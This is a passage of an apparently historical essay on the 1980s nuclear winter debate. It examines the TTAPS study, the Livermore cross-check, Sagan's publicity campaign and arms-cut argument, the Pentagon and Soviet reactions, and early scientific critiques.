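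Both changes MacCracken described had good independent reasons, though a skeptic could find it suspicious that the inputs changed so much and the result did not. The Livermore group considered wars of 10,000 megatons or more "implausible, although not impossible," given the number of submarines at sea and the readiness of the forces, and *Ambio* had used 5,742 megatons a year earlier. Livermore had also arrived at the lower particle density. The authors do not explain anywhere in the record why they made the changes when they did.

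The switch to a 5,000-megaton baseline can be dated only to within a few months. The Livermore report of August 15 describes the TTAPS smoke estimate as one for 10,000 megatons, but says elsewhere that every current study was using roughly half the yield of earlier work, so the team may have been switching that summer. By October 30 Sagan was presenting the 5,000-megaton baseline to the public. The density correction also made the biologists' 10,000-megaton war darker than in the draft.

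### Livermore checks the result

Livermore was one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, and its director emeritus, Edward Teller, was a leading advocate of a strong nuclear arsenal. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) wrote *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* for readers inside the laboratory, and its cover carried a notice against outside distribution. They had no public audience to persuade and no obvious wish to help the disarmament movement.

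They found that smoke could cut visible light at the surface in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more, and cool land in the middle of continents by up to 30°C. The average cooling over all the land in the hemisphere was 5 to 10°C. They said their results were in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS.

Tarter and colleagues were much less sure about the smoke. They thought that the fraction of burned material that became smoke might be as little as a tenth of what TTAPS had assumed, and that there might be half as much fuel on the ground. They considered urban firestorms unlikely, although in the draft these fires sent 40 teragrams of smoke to great heights. Foresters had told them that a forest fire lasts for days or weeks only in dry, windy conditions, which most places have about a tenth of the time. Other errors could mean more smoke, for example if fires consumed more of the fuel or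 rain removed less of the smoke. They judged that the total might be uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

Their agreement with TTAPS is therefore stronger evidence for the physics of the cooling than for any particular temperature. It is also good evidence that people other than disarmament advocates took the theory seriously in 1983.

MacCracken presented some of this work in *Nuclear War* (1983) at an international conference in Erice, Sicily, held from August 19 to 23, ten weeks before the launch. In his simulation, normal January winds spread smoke from four places: the Ohio River basin, the southwestern United States, the Rhine Valley and Moscow. After three days the average optical depth over the Northern Hemisphere was 3.8, the same as in TTAPS. But most of the hemisphere had no smoke, while some large regions had an optical depth above 20.

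Patchy smoke lets through much more light than the same amount of smoke spread evenly. An even layer with an optical depth of 3.8 lets through about 2 percent of direct overhead sunlight. If the same smoke covers only a fifth of the hemisphere, its optical depth there is 19 and almost no direct light gets through. The other four-fifths is in full sun, so the hemisphere as a whole receives about 80 percent of the direct light. MacCracken concluded that a one-dimensional model overestimates the average effect on the hemisphere. The smoke in his model was still patchy after 30 days.

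MacCracken expected a summer war to bring dark, nearly winter-like conditions to the middle latitudes, and a winter war to make that winter somewhat more severe. He thought the direct effect on the Southern Hemisphere might be relatively small. He also expected the smoke to stay in the air longer than his model showed, possibly prolonging the cold for several months. His forecast was serious but milder than the one Sagan gave the public in October.

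### Who paid for the launch

Preparations for a public launch began at about the same time as the scientific review. According to Seitz, Russell Peterson, the president of the Audubon Society and husband of *Ambio*'s editor, sent the *Ambio* issue to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund. Scrivner brought together foundations and scientific organizations interested in disarmament, and about two dozen foundations eventually took part. Sagan assembled a scientific advisory board, drawing heavily on groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists and Physicians for Social Responsibility.

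The organizers hired Porter Novelli, a public relations firm in Washington. Seitz wrote that they paid it a retainer of $80,000 before the April review began. *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, also dated the hiring to April. It cited an interview in which Jack Porter, the firm's chairman, told a newsletter for science writers that the campaign cost $100,000. The two amounts are compatible if the retainer was part of the total. Porter's figure is the better evidence because he had no reason to embarrass his client.

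The exact order of events matters more than the amount, and Seitz is the only source for it. If he is right, the organizers committed to a launch before they knew whether the study would pass review at the meeting. An early contract would have made a bad verdict expensive and embarrassing, but it does not prove that they would have ignored one, because a large conference takes months to prepare.

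Seitz also complained that more money went to video and advertising in the 1984 fiscal year than to the science, but he gave no figures for either. The comparison is also not very informative, because the science was cheap given that the team already had its models.

Porter planned to get the story into outlets with very large audiences, including *The Phil Donahue Show* and *Parade*. In the last week of October the firm worried about competing news, first the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and then the American invasion of Grenada. Porter thought afterwards that both had helped. The military restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters came home with little to write about, and the conference gave them a subject.

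The government-funded National Center for Atmospheric Research also publicized the conference. On October 27 it sent reporters a tip sheet, *Aftermath of Nuclear War* (1983), with the telephone numbers of four of its experts, to help them time their stories to the event. The tip sheet stated flatly that soot and dust from a nuclear war "would cause subfreezing temperatures," although the center's own three-dimensional calculations were still under way.

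### What Sagan told *Parade*'s readers

Sagan was the obvious person to present the results. His television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the best-known scientists in the United States, and he did not work for the government. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack all worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonizing the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Pollack asked Sagan for help, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections. The magazine also cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors, as saying that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper.

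*Parade* published Sagan's article on Sunday, October 30. Smithsonian magazine writes that more than 10 million Americans received the supplement, and Martin puts its circulation at 30 million. The cover showed a globe half in gray shadow and dotted with snow, with the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?"

Most of the numbers in Sagan's *Parade* article match those in the *Science* paper, but he sounded more certain. The paper's abstract describes the results as imprecise and suggests that the threshold for a nuclear winter might be very low, while Sagan wrote that it "is very low." He also left out the paper's correction to inland temperatures for the ocean's warmth.

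Sagan also went further on extinction. TTAPS warned of a serious threat to human survivors, and the biologists wrote that extinction could not be excluded. In *Parade*, Sagan wrote of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species." His phrase is close to the biologists', but it suggests that someone had shown how extinction would happen, which "cannot be excluded" implies nobody had done.

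The least defensible passage is about agreement among scientists. Sagan wrote that more than 100 scientists had carefully scrutinized the results, that only "points of detail" were still in dispute, and that the overall conclusion of subfreezing temperatures in a radioactive gloom for months or longer seemed to be settled. Most specialists who had done the calculation agreed that so much smoke would chill the land severely. But the open questions included the estimate of the amount of smoke, which the Livermore group thought might be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and the effects on the Southern Hemisphere, where Sagan predicted "extremely ominous" effects and MacCracken saw relatively little direct effect.

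Sagan admitted that the team might have left something out and that the effects might be milder than calculated, but he argued that past surprises made further harm more likely. His main example was the 1954 Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with about twice the expected force and the wind shifted at the last minute. Fallout reached Rongelap, more than 200 kilometers away, and most of the children there later developed thyroid disease. He also listed damage to the ozone layer, though Crutzen and Birks's result had weakened that example.

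### "Science, not policy" in Washington

The Conference on the Long-Term Worldwide Biological Consequences of Nuclear War opened the next day, October 31, at the Sheraton Washington Hotel. Sagan told the audience that he wished his subject were only a ghost story for Halloween, as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. About 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader also attended, and his column *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'* describes a ballroom with few empty chairs and many television cameras. Sagan and Ehrlich summarized the findings on the first day. Panels discussed the details on the second day, and Nader noticed that many of the audience did not return for it.

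Four Soviet scientists, including Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, joined by satellite from Moscow and reported that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Their participation made it harder to dismiss the theory as an American peace campaign, but it was less useful as a scientific check because the Soviet calculation shared the TTAPS assumptions about smoke.

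The organizers required speakers to discuss science and leave out policy. Their steering committee felt that nuclear strategy and political implications "would detract from the central scientific message." Martin argues that the rule also protected the scientists' authority, because they were experts on the atmosphere, where few could challenge them, but had no special training or inside knowledge about strategy. The rule's usefulness to activists was immediately clear. Randall Kehler, who coordinated the freeze campaign, told Time that nobody could dismiss the new study as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists."

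During a question period, Nader asked whether a country that launched a successful first strike would be destroying itself, making the attack self-deterring. Sagan answered that this was a policy question he did not want to discuss at length, but added that an attacker could not reliably destroy all the other side's major fixed strategic targets without exceeding the threshold for nuclear winter. Nader replied that Sagan was drawing too fine a line and asked again. This time Sagan said that if Nation A struck only Nation B's forces, there was an "excellent chance" that Nation A would have committed suicide, "even if Nation B has not lifted a finger to retaliate."

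Sagan's answer went beyond science, even though it used letters in place of the superpowers' names. Whether a first strike could succeed was the central question of nuclear strategy, and he had told a room full of reporters that it could not. He also claimed more than the study supported. In the TTAPS counterforce case, which included dust but no fires, the land cooled by only 5 to 10°C. That would damage harvests badly, but it falls far short of an excellent chance of national suicide. Sagan could have defended his answer by pointing out that many military targets are in or near cities, so an attack on them would start large fires. He made this point about targets in his *Foreign Affairs* essay, but it depends on how the attacker chooses targets, which was the kind of question the rule was meant to keep out.

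The rule hardly applied outside the conference hall. Sagan had written in *Parade* the day before that the superpowers had vastly more weapons than they needed for any plausible deterrence, and his essay on arms cuts was about to appear in *Foreign Affairs*.

### The status of the paper on October 30

According to a Smithsonian magazine article published more than three decades later, *Science* had accepted the TTAPS paper when Sagan decided in October to take the story to the public. The article does not give the date of acceptance. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan cited both papers as "in press" at *Science*, but he also described the Washington conference as already over. The essay therefore confirms that the journal had accepted them by the end of the year, but not by October 30. The TTAPS paper had probably been accepted but not yet published on that day.

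The text may not have been final. Sagan called the paper "Global Atmospheric Consequences of Nuclear War" in both *Parade* and *Foreign Affairs*, but *Science* published it as "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions."

Seitz charged that the team had shown the study to a chosen few "instead of going through the ordinary peer-review process." He weakened the charge in the same article by writing that a passage from the biologists' paper had failed peer review and never appeared in *Science*, so the journal must have reviewed at least that paper. In their reply to him, the TTAPS authors defended the peer review of their work.

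Seitz's complaint about the supporting data is stronger. He wrote that the *Science* paper replaced 136 pages of details with a reference marked "In preparation," and that the team had still not published them three years later. The specialists who received the long report in the spring could check many of the assumptions, as the Livermore group did. Although the paper had been peer reviewed, most other scientists could not check the assumptions or repeat the calculation, even after it was published on December 23.

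### Reasons for going public, and the objections

Sagan thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity. In the early 1980s he told colleagues planning the Galileo space probe that he would do little for them for about a year, because he was busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust." Some Reagan administration officials believed the United States could win, or at least survive, a nuclear war, and Sagan did not expect a journal article to change their minds.

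This is a good reason for publicity, but it does not explain why the publicity had to come before the paper. The campaign could have started on December 23, when everyone could read the paper. *Reason* argued that publicity before publication damages honest inquiry and compared it to stock-market manipulation. It also claimed, without citing evidence, that most scientists agreed. The comparison is overblown, but the early publicity did cause practical harm. For eight weeks, reporters and officials who wanted a second opinion had to ask scientists who either were among the few with access to the drafts or had not read the study.

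Sagan also argued from the stakes. In *Parade*, he asked whether, with billions of lives at risk, it was more conservative to assume that the truth would be better than the calculations or worse. The obvious objection is that Sagan himself opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by writing that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. Seitz put that sentence at the head of his own article. Scientists can follow both principles by warning the public early and explaining how weak the evidence is.

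A committee of the National Research Council took roughly this position in December 1984, in a summary that Joseph Knox of Livermore circulated with *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (1984). Some reviewers had told the committee that the only scientifically valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee published estimates anyway, arguing that the stakes might be too high to wait for a strong case and that people would mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. It called its findings interim, declined to endorse any specific number with confidence, and warned that some of the underlying analysis had not yet been peer reviewed. The committee was not wholly independent, since Turco, Toon and Birks were members, and Knox thought it had still played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires. Even so, its caveats were much plainer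 than Sagan's. By this standard, the main fault of the *Parade* article was its claim that scientists agreed, rather than its timing.

The organizers could also have waited only a few weeks longer, for the American Geophysical Union's meeting in December. In August the Livermore group expected several teams to present their results together there. Reporters at the meeting could have compared the TTAPS temperatures for the middle of continents with Livermore's average land cooling of 5 to 10°C, and asked both groups why the amount of smoke was so uncertain.

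## The case for deep arms cuts and the response in Washington and Moscow, 1983 to 1987

Sagan set out his political argument in the winter 1983–84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. The people he thanked for discussing the essay or reviewing a draft ranged from Teller to George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow who wanted to cut the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 84 percent. Sagan wanted to cut them by more than 90 percent. His argument has five steps:

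1. Apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims do.
2. The new findings on nuclear winter are that well supported.
3. There is a rough threshold, at about 100 teragrams of smoke or 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads, above which a war could cause a climatic catastrophe.
4. Nobody can guarantee that leaders and machines will prevent a nuclear war forever.
5. The world's arsenals must therefore fall below the threshold.

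### How good the evidence had to be

The first step is a rule about what to believe. Later in the essay Sagan added a rule about what to do: in such a grave and uncertain matter it is "wise to contemplate the worst," especially if the worst is not extremely unlikely. He supported this with an estimate of what extinction would cost. If the population stays the same, people live for about 100 years and humanity lasts another ten million, some 500 trillion people are still to be born:

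$$5\times10^{9}\ \text{people} \times \frac{10^{7}\ \text{years}}{10^{2}\ \text{years}} = 5\times10^{14}.$$

Sagan concluded that extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. On that arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction matters as much as the certain death of hundreds of millions of people. Even very weak evidence for nuclear winter would then support his case, so the first step of his argument would matter little. The same arithmetic could count against arms cuts if someone showed that the cuts made an all-out war even slightly more likely. Sagan still needed some estimate of the probabilities, which he did not give.

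For his second step, Sagan pointed to half a dozen confirming calculations, most of which had used similar figures for smoke. He also wrote that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had "come to similar conclusions," and cited a report in press. The panel, a National Research Council committee, published its interim findings a year later, in December 1984. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the uncertain quantities was near the mild end of its range. This finding was good reason to take nuclear winter seriously, but it was weaker than Sagan's statement that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions," and it fell short of the higher standard he had set himself.

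### Where the threshold was

Sagan's threshold in warheads is much less certain than his threshold in smoke, because the amount of smoke depends on what the warheads hit. In the TTAPS baseline war, 10,400 explosions produced 225 teragrams of smoke, or about 22,000 tonnes each. At that rate, producing 100 teragrams would take about 4,600 explosions, more than twice the top of Sagan's range. If only 500 warheads were used, each would have to produce 200,000 tonnes, about nine times the baseline average, which is conceivable only if nearly all of them exploded over cities. Sagan acknowledged that his range might be too high for airbursts over cities and too low for ground bursts.

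American intelligence analysts objected to the word "threshold" in a footnote to a secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). Water boils at 100°C and not at 99, they wrote, but no single extra warhead would cause a nuclear winter. They thought it more realistic to expect a continuum of worsening effects, and preferred to define any threshold by the mass of smoke. Sagan had a physical reason to expect a rapid change, because surface temperature fell steeply at an absorption optical depth of about 1. But this did not give negotiators an exact number to aim for, and the three-dimensional climate models of the next few years further weakened the case for a sharp threshold.

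Sagan also asked for smaller cuts than his own figures implied. He counted about 18,000 strategic warheads in the American and Soviet arsenals. A 90 percent cut would leave 1,800, close to the top of his range for the threshold, and reaching 500 would take a 97 percent cut. Yet he wrote that a prudent policy would assume a threshold below the low end of the range. Sagan and Turco later wrote that the world should move quickly to abolition if research put the threshold at about a hundred weapons for each side, according to *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of the strategic debate.

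### Accidents, and the danger to cities

The fourth step is the strongest. Sagan argued that with arsenals well below the threshold, no combination of computer failure, carelessness, miscalculation and "madness in high office" could cause a nuclear winter. This argument applies even if war is unlikely in any given year. With an illustrative risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of a century without war would be $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent.

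Disarmament could change both the chance of war and the choice of targets. Sagan estimated that a convincing first strike on the other side's land-based forces would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, because each side had more than a thousand silos and each target needed two or three warheads. A country with only a few hundred warheads could not threaten a large missile force, so it would probably aim at cities. Five hundred warheads on cities could produce more smoke than several thousand on silos in open country.

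Sagan saw part of this problem. He wanted limits on the yield of the remaining warheads, to reduce the burning of cities. He also recognized that as arsenals shrank, an attacker would at some point be able to destroy almost all the other side's silos without crossing the threshold for nuclear winter, so each side would need a retaliatory force that could survive, such as submarines.

The objection undermines Sagan's assurance that below the threshold "at least the worst could not happen." A world total of 1,500 warheads, all aimed at cities, would be less safe than his range suggests. Only a total in the low hundreds would limit the smoke wherever the warheads were aimed. The objection does not defeat the case for cuts, however, since a country with 10,000 warheads can burn cities too.

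### Opposite conclusions from the same science

Rueter and Kalil found that hawks and doves both used nuclear winter to support policies they already favored. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, newer weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defense. Doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament, or a deterrent based only on the threat of mutual destruction. Rueter and Kalil also describe a "pragmatic Center" with more flexible views.

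Part of this disagreement was reasonable, because climate science covers only one of two factors:

$$\text{expected climate damage} = P(\text{war}) \times \text{damage if there is a war}.$$

Smaller, more accurate warheads could reduce the damage, and Sagan wrote that even several thousand low-yield warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding might not cause a nuclear winter. He opposed them mainly because they would be "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon," and so might make war more likely. The Defense Department made the same kind of argument against him when it warned that dramatic unilateral cuts would increase the risk of nuclear attack, and a better climate model could not settle either claim.

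The implications for deterrence were just as ambiguous. If a first strike would be suicidal, as Sagan had told the Washington conference, a large arsenal is more dangerous to use but also less likely to be used. Nuclear winter can deter the other side only if it believes the theory, and Sagan pointed out that a doomsday machine is useless if the adversary does not know about it.

Sagan wrote that even optimistic experts expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles to get through a missile defense, and that most competent estimates ran from 50 to 99 percent. In a full exchange of 18,000 warheads, 5 percent would be 900, already within his threshold range for nuclear winter. He also expected the other side to build more missiles to overcome the defense. The Defense Department replied that the United States had left itself open to attack since the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and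 that the Soviet Union had quadrupled its weapons anyway.

### Congress and the Pentagon

The Pentagon took nuclear winter seriously in private. In February 1984 its Defense Nuclear Agency gave a briefing on the "atmospheric trauma" that smoke from a nuclear war could cause, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. After prodding by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Congress asked for a public review that *Nuclear winter attracts additional scrutiny* (1984) described as, in effect, an environmental impact statement for nuclear war. The defense authorization act for 1985 gave the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, until March 1 to review the science and evaluate what it meant for weapons, arms control and civil defense.

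Congress also held hearings in 1984. In July the Joint Economic Committee heard witnesses including the retired admiral Noel Gayler, an advocate of deep cuts. In September a House subcommittee heard Sagan, Teller, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Soviet scientists (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war*, 1984).

Weinberger's reply was the Department of Defense's 17-page report *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). The report accepted that smoke and dust could cool at least the northern middle latitudes, but denied that anyone could predict the size of the effect "even in gross terms." It quoted a Pentagon advisory panel that thought the evidence could not rule out either months of freezing or a war with no long-term climatic effects.

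Their main example was a new study by Small and Bush of fires outside cities. Small and Bush calculated local weather, fuel and the spread of fire for 3,500 hypothetical targets, and got 30 times less smoke than TTAPS in July and almost 300 times less in January. The discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because about 137 of the 225 teragrams of smoke in the TTAPS baseline came from cities and suburbs. Dividing the other 88 by 30 brings the total down to about 140 teragrams, still above Sagan's threshold. Urban smoke was the more important uncertainty, and Small and Bush had not studied it.

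On policy, the department concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program, all remained "fundamentally sound." It made four main points:

- American strategy did not target populations, and over 20 years the stockpile had shrunk by some 30 percent in number and nearly fourfold in total yield.
- The United States could not rely on nuclear winter to deter the Soviet Union, because nobody could know whether Soviet leaders believed in it.
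- The arms cuts within reach would not greatly reduce the consequences of a large war.
- Even a single-layer missile defense might do more for the climate than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

The first point is less convincing than the other two. Many military targets are in or near cities, so a war plan can burn cities without targeting their residents. Rueter and Kalil add that in the late 1980s the Pentagon still wanted large warheads and still planned attacks on cities. The second point is a good answer to anyone who thought that nuclear winter made deterrence unnecessary. The third agrees with Sagan's own numbers. The administration had proposed a limit of 5,000 ballistic missile warheads for each side, a cut of about a third, which would have left 10,000 in all.

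The department was also inconsistent about uncertainty. It said that too little was known to design new measures against climatic effects, and the government's emergency agency gave the same reason for leaving civil defense plans unchanged. Yet the department also wrote that the possibility of such effects "adds urgency" to the weapons programs already under way. Evidence good enough to speed up modernization would also have justified at least studying other choices.

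Sagan made a similar complaint at a House hearing on March 14, 1985, where he clashed with a senior Pentagon official. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, he said that the Pentagon had used the review to justify the administration's policies and that he would give a graduate student a D for it, "or maybe a 'C minus'" if he were in a good mood. He testified again in October, before the Senate Armed Services Committee.

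By then the consulting firm Palomar had written a more searching study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. The Los Angeles Times obtained the 73-page study under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on it in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Palomar warned that moving people from cities to the countryside, as civil defense plans required, "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival." The study was not official policy, but it shows that analysts could examine the implications of nuclear winter without first settling how much smoke a nuclear war would produce.

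### Soviet models and Soviet propaganda

In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Center in Moscow made the main Soviet calculation, a three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter that let the ocean's temperature change. Aleksandrov had adapted an American model from 1971, with only two atmospheric layers and grid cells 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. One simulated year took 40 hours on his Soviet computer, compared with about eight minutes on an American Cray-1.

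The simulation also contained a serious error, which the Soviet affairs analyst Goure (1986) describes in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*. The TTAPS figure for optical depth covered both scattered and absorbed light, but Aleksandrov and Stenchikov treated all of it as absorbed. MacCracken estimated that this was equivalent to about 1,000 teragrams of smoke in the air instead of 225. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague cut the optical depth from 7 to 2.2, which, by the formula for a direct beam, raises the share of overhead sunlight passing through the smoke from 0.1 percent to 11 percent. The new results were milder, and Soviet writers on nuclear winter ignored them.

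The error had already reached Western readers. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan cited the 1983 Soviet simulation for temperature drops of 15 to more than 40°C over much of the globe, including India and Saudi Arabia. He called it "still very crude," but used it in a passage warning that countries far from the war could collapse even if no bombs fell on them. The simulation's temperatures were poor evidence for that warning, though the loss of food imports supports it.

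In *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, Goure (1985) concluded that Soviet scientists had not independently confirmed anything. They had taken their war scenarios and smoke figures from the West and never answered Sagan's request for data on Soviet bomb tests and large fires. Goure thought Moscow saw the theory mainly as a chance to influence Western opinion and weaken support for American weapons programs. He found no sign that the theory had changed Soviet strategic doctrine, weapons programs or civil defense. In March 1984, for example, the president of the Soviet Academy warned that a nuclear war might make the world uninhabitable, and in the same speech urged scientists to develop better defense technology.

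The Soviet government, which promoted nuclear winter abroad, also limited what its own citizens heard. A 1984 directive to civil defense instructors required that knowledge of modern weapons not "morally disarm our people." Independent peace activists in the Moscow Trust Group, founded in 1982, spread the warnings about nuclear winter without official permission, and the authorities harassed and jailed some of them. In 1985 a court sentenced one member, the physician Vladimir Brodsky, to three years for hooliganism. Given that charge, it is hard to tell how much he was punished for the message and how much for organizing outside the party's control.

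Goure's judgment calls for some caution because he worked under contract to the Defense Nuclear Agency and relied on open sources, which could not reveal what Soviet leaders privately believed. The Pentagon's 1985 report repeats his findings on the Soviet Union, in places almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm them.

The CIA assessment of December 1984 drew on more sources and reached a similar conclusion. CIA analysts did not expect nuclear winter research alone to change any Soviet weapons program. They thought Soviet officials would demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof," because the theory conflicted with a strategy of massive strikes. But the analysts admitted that they did not know the leaders' private views. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who directed the Soviet work, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defense minister and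 the chief of the general staff. The analysts suggested watching for larger food stockpiles as an early sign that the leadership had begun to worry.

### Did it help to bring arms reductions?

Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible," according to the National Security Archive. In a February 1985 interview with *The New York Times*, he recalled the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption in 1815, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could have that effect. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

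The best evidence that nuclear winter contributed comes from Gorbachev. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was in a position to know, and Velikhov's briefings show how the idea could have reached Soviet leaders. But Gorbachev spoke 13 years after the treaty, and he had other strong reasons to cut arms, including their cost. The CIA and Goure do not directly contradict him, because the CIA wrote before he took power and Goure's research ended in mid-1986.

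Historians have mostly doubted that the theory had much political effect, and the terms of the 1987 treaty support that view. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles it banned in 1981, two years before nuclear winter was publicized, and the treaty did not cut the long-range arsenals that Sagan most wanted to reduce. Rueter and Kalil also noted that several major books on nuclear strategy from 1989 and 1990, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon, did not discuss nuclear winter.

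Nuclear winter probably strengthened the resolve of some people who already wanted reductions, perhaps including Gorbachev. In his remark, he did not identify any cut that he would not have made otherwise.

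## Better climate models and the nuclear autumn revision, 1984 to 1990

Sagan's argument for arms cuts rested on temperatures calculated for a single column of air. Between 1984 and 1986 several groups repeated the calculation with general circulation models, which compute winds, rain and temperature in three dimensions over the globe. They found less cooling than TTAPS had, largely because winds carried warm sea air over the land. They also found that sunlight would lift much of the smoke to heights where rain could not remove it. Scientists disagreed about the size of the revision, partly because they compared the new results with different figures from 1983.

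### The objections of Singer, Maddox and Teller

The physicist Fred Singer of the University of Virginia published an early criticism in *The Wall Street Journal* in February 1984. He accepted that Sagan's scenario might be correct, but thought the prediction was too uncertain to be useful. He argued that smoke, dust and gases from the fires might trap heat near the ground, so the surface could even become warmer. He developed the argument in *Nature* that August.

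According to Muench and colleagues, he calculated that smoldering fires would release 50 watts per square meter if they burned an ounce of fuel per square foot each day. That is several times the 8 watts of sunlight that reached the ground at the darkest point in the TTAPS model. Starley Thompson, Stephen Schneider and Curt Covey of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado replied that the fires would supply only about 1 watt when averaged over all the land between 30 and 70 degrees north, while that land would lose 200 to 300 watts of sunlight.

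Their reply is convincing. An ounce per square foot is about 300 grams per square meter, and that band contains about 60 million square kilometers of land. Heating all of it in Singer's way would take about 18,000 teragrams of fuel a day. SCOPE estimated that the cities of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union held more than 10,000 teragrams of wood and paper, which the fires would use up within a day or so.

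Singer also expected the fires to double the water vapor over the burning areas, which would strengthen the greenhouse effect there. The NCAR group agreed but calculated that the effect would fall to a hundredth of its original strength once the vapor had spread over the hemisphere.

Singer had a stronger argument about the size of the smoke particles. When small particles stick together, the same mass of smoke blocks less sunlight and more infrared. The TTAPS team answered that the infrared effect was too small to matter. But when Ramaswamy and Kiehl included the effect in their one-dimensional model in 1985, the surface cooled by about 7°C less. They also calculated that if soot particles grew from 0.05 to 0.5 micrometers in radius, the optical depth of their smoke layer would drop from 6 to 1.3, and the share of sunlight reaching the ground would rise from 2 to 17 percent. Singer had therefore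 identified two valid reasons to expect milder cooling, though neither made warming likely.

In March 1984 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, complained that the TTAPS team still had not published the promised details of its assumptions, and that its simple model probably exaggerated the cold because it left out the atmosphere's own responses to the smoke. He expected the severity of a nuclear winter to vary from place to place as much as the weather does. He concluded that people who refused to believe in a long winter after a nuclear war "can not easily be refuted." The team could have met the first complaint by publishing its data, but meeting the second required better models. The same issue of *Nature* carried the first results from one.

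Writing in *Nature* in August 1984, Teller concentrated on rainout, asking how much soot rain would remove during the two weeks the smoke would take to spread. He cited a measurement from only one forest fire, where the cloud above the flames contained fewer of the smallest soot particles than expected. He called the idea of severe climatic change "dubious rather than robust" but added that nobody had ruled it out.

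The evidence on rainout remained thin. Robert Banta, one of the Air Force reviewers, ran five simulations of smoke plumes over burning cities, and in most of them rain removed less than 5 percent of the smoke. In August 1985 foresters in Chapleau, Ontario, burned 6.4 square kilometers of felled timber. Turco watched the smoke rise to about 6 kilometers under a cloud that produced no visible rain. No aircraft sampled the plume, so nobody could measure whether the cloud had captured soot. That summer Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington tried and failed to get money for research flights over large forest fires in the American West. The Defense Nuclear Agency agreed that the fires were a research opportunity but did not consider them a good one.

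Smoke that escaped the first rain might cause more rain later. Researchers at the British Meteorological Office simulated a patch of smoke 150 kilometers across on a fair June day. By the afternoon, sunlight had warmed the smoke enough to lift the air and form high clouds that did not appear in a run without smoke. The clouds held enough water for rain, but the rain would have evaporated in the dry air below. The simulation covered only 12 hours and did not include water capturing smoke, so it shows a way for smoke to leave the air but not how much would.

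In a letter to *Science*, C. Kearny argued that collapsed buildings would bury much of the fuel in cities, and that TTAPS had overestimated smoke from forest fires by a factor of 10. The TTAPS team replied that rubble had burned in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They also recalculated the forest fires with half the burned area and got only slightly less smoke, because the fires were more intense and consumed more fuel. Small and Bush's much lower estimate later gave Kearny some support. However, *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) reported that a further analysis raised Small and Bush's fuel figures about tenfold. By then, both sides agreed that cities would matter more than forests.

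### Three-dimensional models with fixed smoke

Covey, Schneider and Thompson published the first NCAR results in March 1984. They simulated an even layer of smoke between 30 and 60 degrees north, from 1 to 11 kilometers up, with an absorption optical depth of 3. The smoke could not move or wash out during the 20 simulated days, but winds, clouds and temperatures could respond to it.

The cooling depended heavily on the season. Between days 10 and 15, land under the smoke was on average 25°C colder than normal in July, 18°C in April and 4°C in January. In the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees fell below freezing within ten days. Western Europe and the western United States, which get their air from the ocean, cooled much less.

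Teller wrote that these results reduced the cooling by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on the season. Physics Today gives a maximum cooling of about 35°C for the first nuclear winter calculations. Compared with that figure, the cooling was smaller by a factor of about 9 in January but only 1.4 in July. For a summer war, the first three-dimensional results were therefore much closer to TTAPS than Teller suggested.

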